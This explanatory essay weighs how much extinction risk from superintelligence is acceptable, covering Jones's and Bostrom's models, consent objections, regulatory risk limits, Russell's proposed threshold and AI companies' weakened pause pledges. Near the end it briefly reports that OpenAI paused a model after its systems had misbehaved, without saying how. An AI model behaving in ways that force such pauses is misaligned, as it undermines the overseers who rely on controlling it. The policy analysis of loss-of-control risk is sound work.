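Even if safety work lowers the total risk, people still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has tried to calculate this by weighing the chance of extinction against the wealth AI might create.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) first imagines that AI raises consumption by 10% for every year people run it, with a 1% chance of extinction each year. Economists value a year of American life at about $250,000, or roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. The expected loss from another year of AI is therefore 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's, which is less than the 10% gain, so the AI is worth running. If the yearly chance of extinction were 2%, the expected loss would be 12% and people should switch the AI off at once. Jones says these risk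 figures are "completely made up".

At a 1% yearly risk of extinction, how long people should run the AI depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and people should run the AI for 40 years. They would then be 55 times richer, having accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a risk of about 4%.

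The results differ so much because well-being has an upper limit when γ is above 1. When γ is 2, the average American already has six-sevenths of the most well-being that money could bring. Even infinite wealth would add only the remaining seventh, and people would be risking the six-sevenths they already have to get it.

In his second model, people face a single risk of extinction when they introduce the AI. Without it, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the largest risk worth taking, depending on what AI does for growth and for the death rate:

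| How fast wealth loses its value | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite wealth, same death rate | Infinite wealth, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| Fastest (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In this model, longer life matters far more than wealth if γ is 2 or more. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does.

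Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite wealth and γ at 2, Jones finds that reducing the discount on future well-being lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't affect the death rate, but raises it from 30.4% to 91.2% if AI halves the death rate. The risk rises in the second case because every later generation would also live longer, and the model adds up all their well-being.

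These figures are more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for choosing a limit. In the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies also counts as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's own risk is the same. Jones notes that many people would disagree, and that this could justify lower limits. Extinction would also prevent all later generations, whereas the survivors of a disaster that killed 10% could rebuild.

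Jones also leaves out the possibility of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) extends the model to allow for this. A correction in August 2025 reported that the original code had missed the best solution in some cases, where pausing was better than going ahead immediately.

### What speed is worth to people now alive

Waiting also means that people keep dying of diseases that a superintelligence might cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates when launching it would be best for people already alive. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

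In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33%.

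Those limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. When people can wait, Bostrom finds that the best delay depends on the risk today and on how quickly safety work reduces it:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting at 5% | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8.1 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
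| 50% | Wait 6.8 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |

The reductions are relative, so a 10% reduction takes a risk of 20% down to 18%. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from the launch by more than the share of people who would die that year but could otherwise have lived to benefit. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year before the launch. When safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the two sides balance at a risk of about 19%, where each is about two percentage points. So in this model people should launch while there is still nearly a one-in-five chance that everyone will die.

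That number is sensitive to the assumed death rate. Bostrom reports that 170,000 people die every day, about 62 million a year, or under 0.8% of the world's population. His 2.5% is more than three times as high because he spreads people's deaths evenly over time, while most people alive today are young and will die decades from now. With the real death rate, the break-even risk is about 6% instead of 19%, though it would rise as today's population ages. Starting from a risk of 20%, the best delay would then be several years instead of eight months.

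The best time to launch also depends on other assumptions. If people value next year's life 3% less than this year's, the best wait grows from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life today, launching now is best. In a more detailed model, safety work speeds up once researchers can study the finished system, so Bostrom often recommends developing it quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before deployment.

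The calculation leaves out everyone not yet born. If those people count, the benefits of a delay that cuts the risk of extinction by even one percentage point could far outweigh the harms, as Bostrom's earlier work implies. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with a warning that other important factors would affect which timing is best overall. In the discussion below it, someone who appears to be Bostrom writes that he wouldn't argue that considering only existing people is the correct approach. It is therefore a misreading to quote the 97% as his view of how much risk is acceptable.

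### Who has agreed to the risk

The consent objection is that good odds don't give anyone the right to launch a dangerous superintelligence without the consent of the people it would endanger. A company that launched one would be risking the lives of eight billion people, nearly all of whom it had never asked. Similarly, a stranger who drugged you and performed heart surgery on you would have wronged you even if the operation was likely to prolong your life.

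Different people would also choose different launch dates. Bostrom acknowledges that people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are comfortable and secure. His waiting rule can give two people dates so far apart that the average would suit neither. If safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year, someone with a 10% chance of dying each year should want to launch once the risk falls to about 48%. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that success would bring, so she loses almost nothing by waiting a year, and even a small reduction in risk is worth the delay.

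If consent required everyone to agree, however, people couldn't drive cars or build power stations, since both put strangers at risk. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a more workable standard, under which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger pedestrians, but most pedestrians also benefit from roads, and the law makes drivers carry insurance and punishes recklessness. Superintelligence could meet this standard only if its benefits reached nearly everyone, and no insurer could compensate people for extinction as insurers do for car accidents.

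Supporters of an early launch can reply that a ban also affects people who never agreed to it. A dying patient might want to take the chance, and a ban would stop her. But there is a difference between failing to save people and killing them. Most people think a doctor may not kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Someone who rejects that distinction will find the consent objection much weaker and Bostrom's kind of calculation more persuasive.

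In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last at least until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it. The two conditions involve different questions, because scientists can judge whether a system meets a given safety standard, but they have no special right to decide what risks other people should take.

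The statement is weak because it sets no threshold for how much risk counts as safe or how much agreement counts as a consensus. Half of the AI researchers in Grace's survey gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar disaster, so the first condition is a long way from being met. The second raises a different problem, since a majority in one country can't consent for the rest of the world. Still, asking for broad support is much closer to consent than leaving the decision to a few companies.

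A ban is easiest to justify if governments can enforce it everywhere and if waiting makes AI safer. If only careful developers obeyed it, the ban might leave only reckless ones building AI. A long ban might also achieve less than a shorter pause just before deployment if safety research depended on building more powerful systems, as Bostrom partly assumes.

### Numerical limits

Regulators in other fields set limits on risk without asking each person for consent. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for the public. The stricter limit for the public roughly reflects consent, because workers choose their jobs and are paid for them.

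The regulator's guideline for an accident that could kill 50 people at once is a yearly chance of no more than 1 in 5,000. If the limit became stricter in proportion to the number of deaths, a risk of killing eight billion people would have to stay below about 1 in 800 billion a year. The guideline wasn't designed for extinction, and nobody could show that an AI system met such a limit. Still, the comparison shows how much the acceptable risk depends on whether people consider the danger to one person or to everyone together.

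Stuart Russell has asked companies to prove that they can keep the yearly risk of losing control below one in 100 million, in line with what he says regulators require of nuclear reactors. That allows a total risk of about one in a million over a century. Jones's limit of 4.9%, from his model with 10% growth and γ at 2, is about 49,000 times as high. Russell starts from the risk society tolerates from a dangerous industry, while Jones asks how much risk an impartial planner would accept for extraordinary benefits. People who expect AI to end most disease will find Russell's limit far too strict, but anyone who thinks a company has no right to gamble with their lives will object that Jones's is far too lax.

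AI companies have mostly avoided setting a numerical limit on risk. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that the companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. It recommended that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make theirs measurable. A numerical limit would be useful only if there were a credible way to estimate the risk, and nobody has one yet. Until someone does, Russell's limit would effectively ban the most powerful systems, which may be what a cautious regulator should want.

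### Pledges to pause, and actual pauses

The Future of Life Institute reported that by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached their own danger thresholds. Some had made pausing depend on what their competitors did. Russell, one of the institute's reviewers, accused companies of now planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

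Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. That is a good reason to be careful with the grades, which depend on judgment. It matters less for the pledges, because anyone can compare a company's old policy with its new one.

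A company that will pause only if its competitors do isn't necessarily being cynical, since stopping alone may leave the lead to a more reckless company. This is a version of the claim that safer AI is better if somebody will build it anyway. But every company can make the same argument about the others, and their decisions to continue help make the technology seem inevitable. The companies could avoid this by agreeing to stop together, or governments could require them to stop. David Krueger, another of the reviewers, welcomed what he called chief executives' recent gestures towards coordinating a pause or slowdown, but said they still weren't telling people how urgent the risk was.

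In 2026, OpenAI delayed frontier training runs after the Hugging Face break-in and separately paused internal use of another model. So competition doesn't make pausing impossible, even for a leading company with rivals close behind.

But these pauses were narrower than the old pledges. OpenAI stopped after its systems had already misbehaved, and it could repair the faults and resume. The pledges were supposed to make companies stop before a dangerous system did any harm, even if they didn't know how to make it safe or how long that would take. A company would lose far more by keeping such a promise, which is probably why the promise needs to bind its rivals too.
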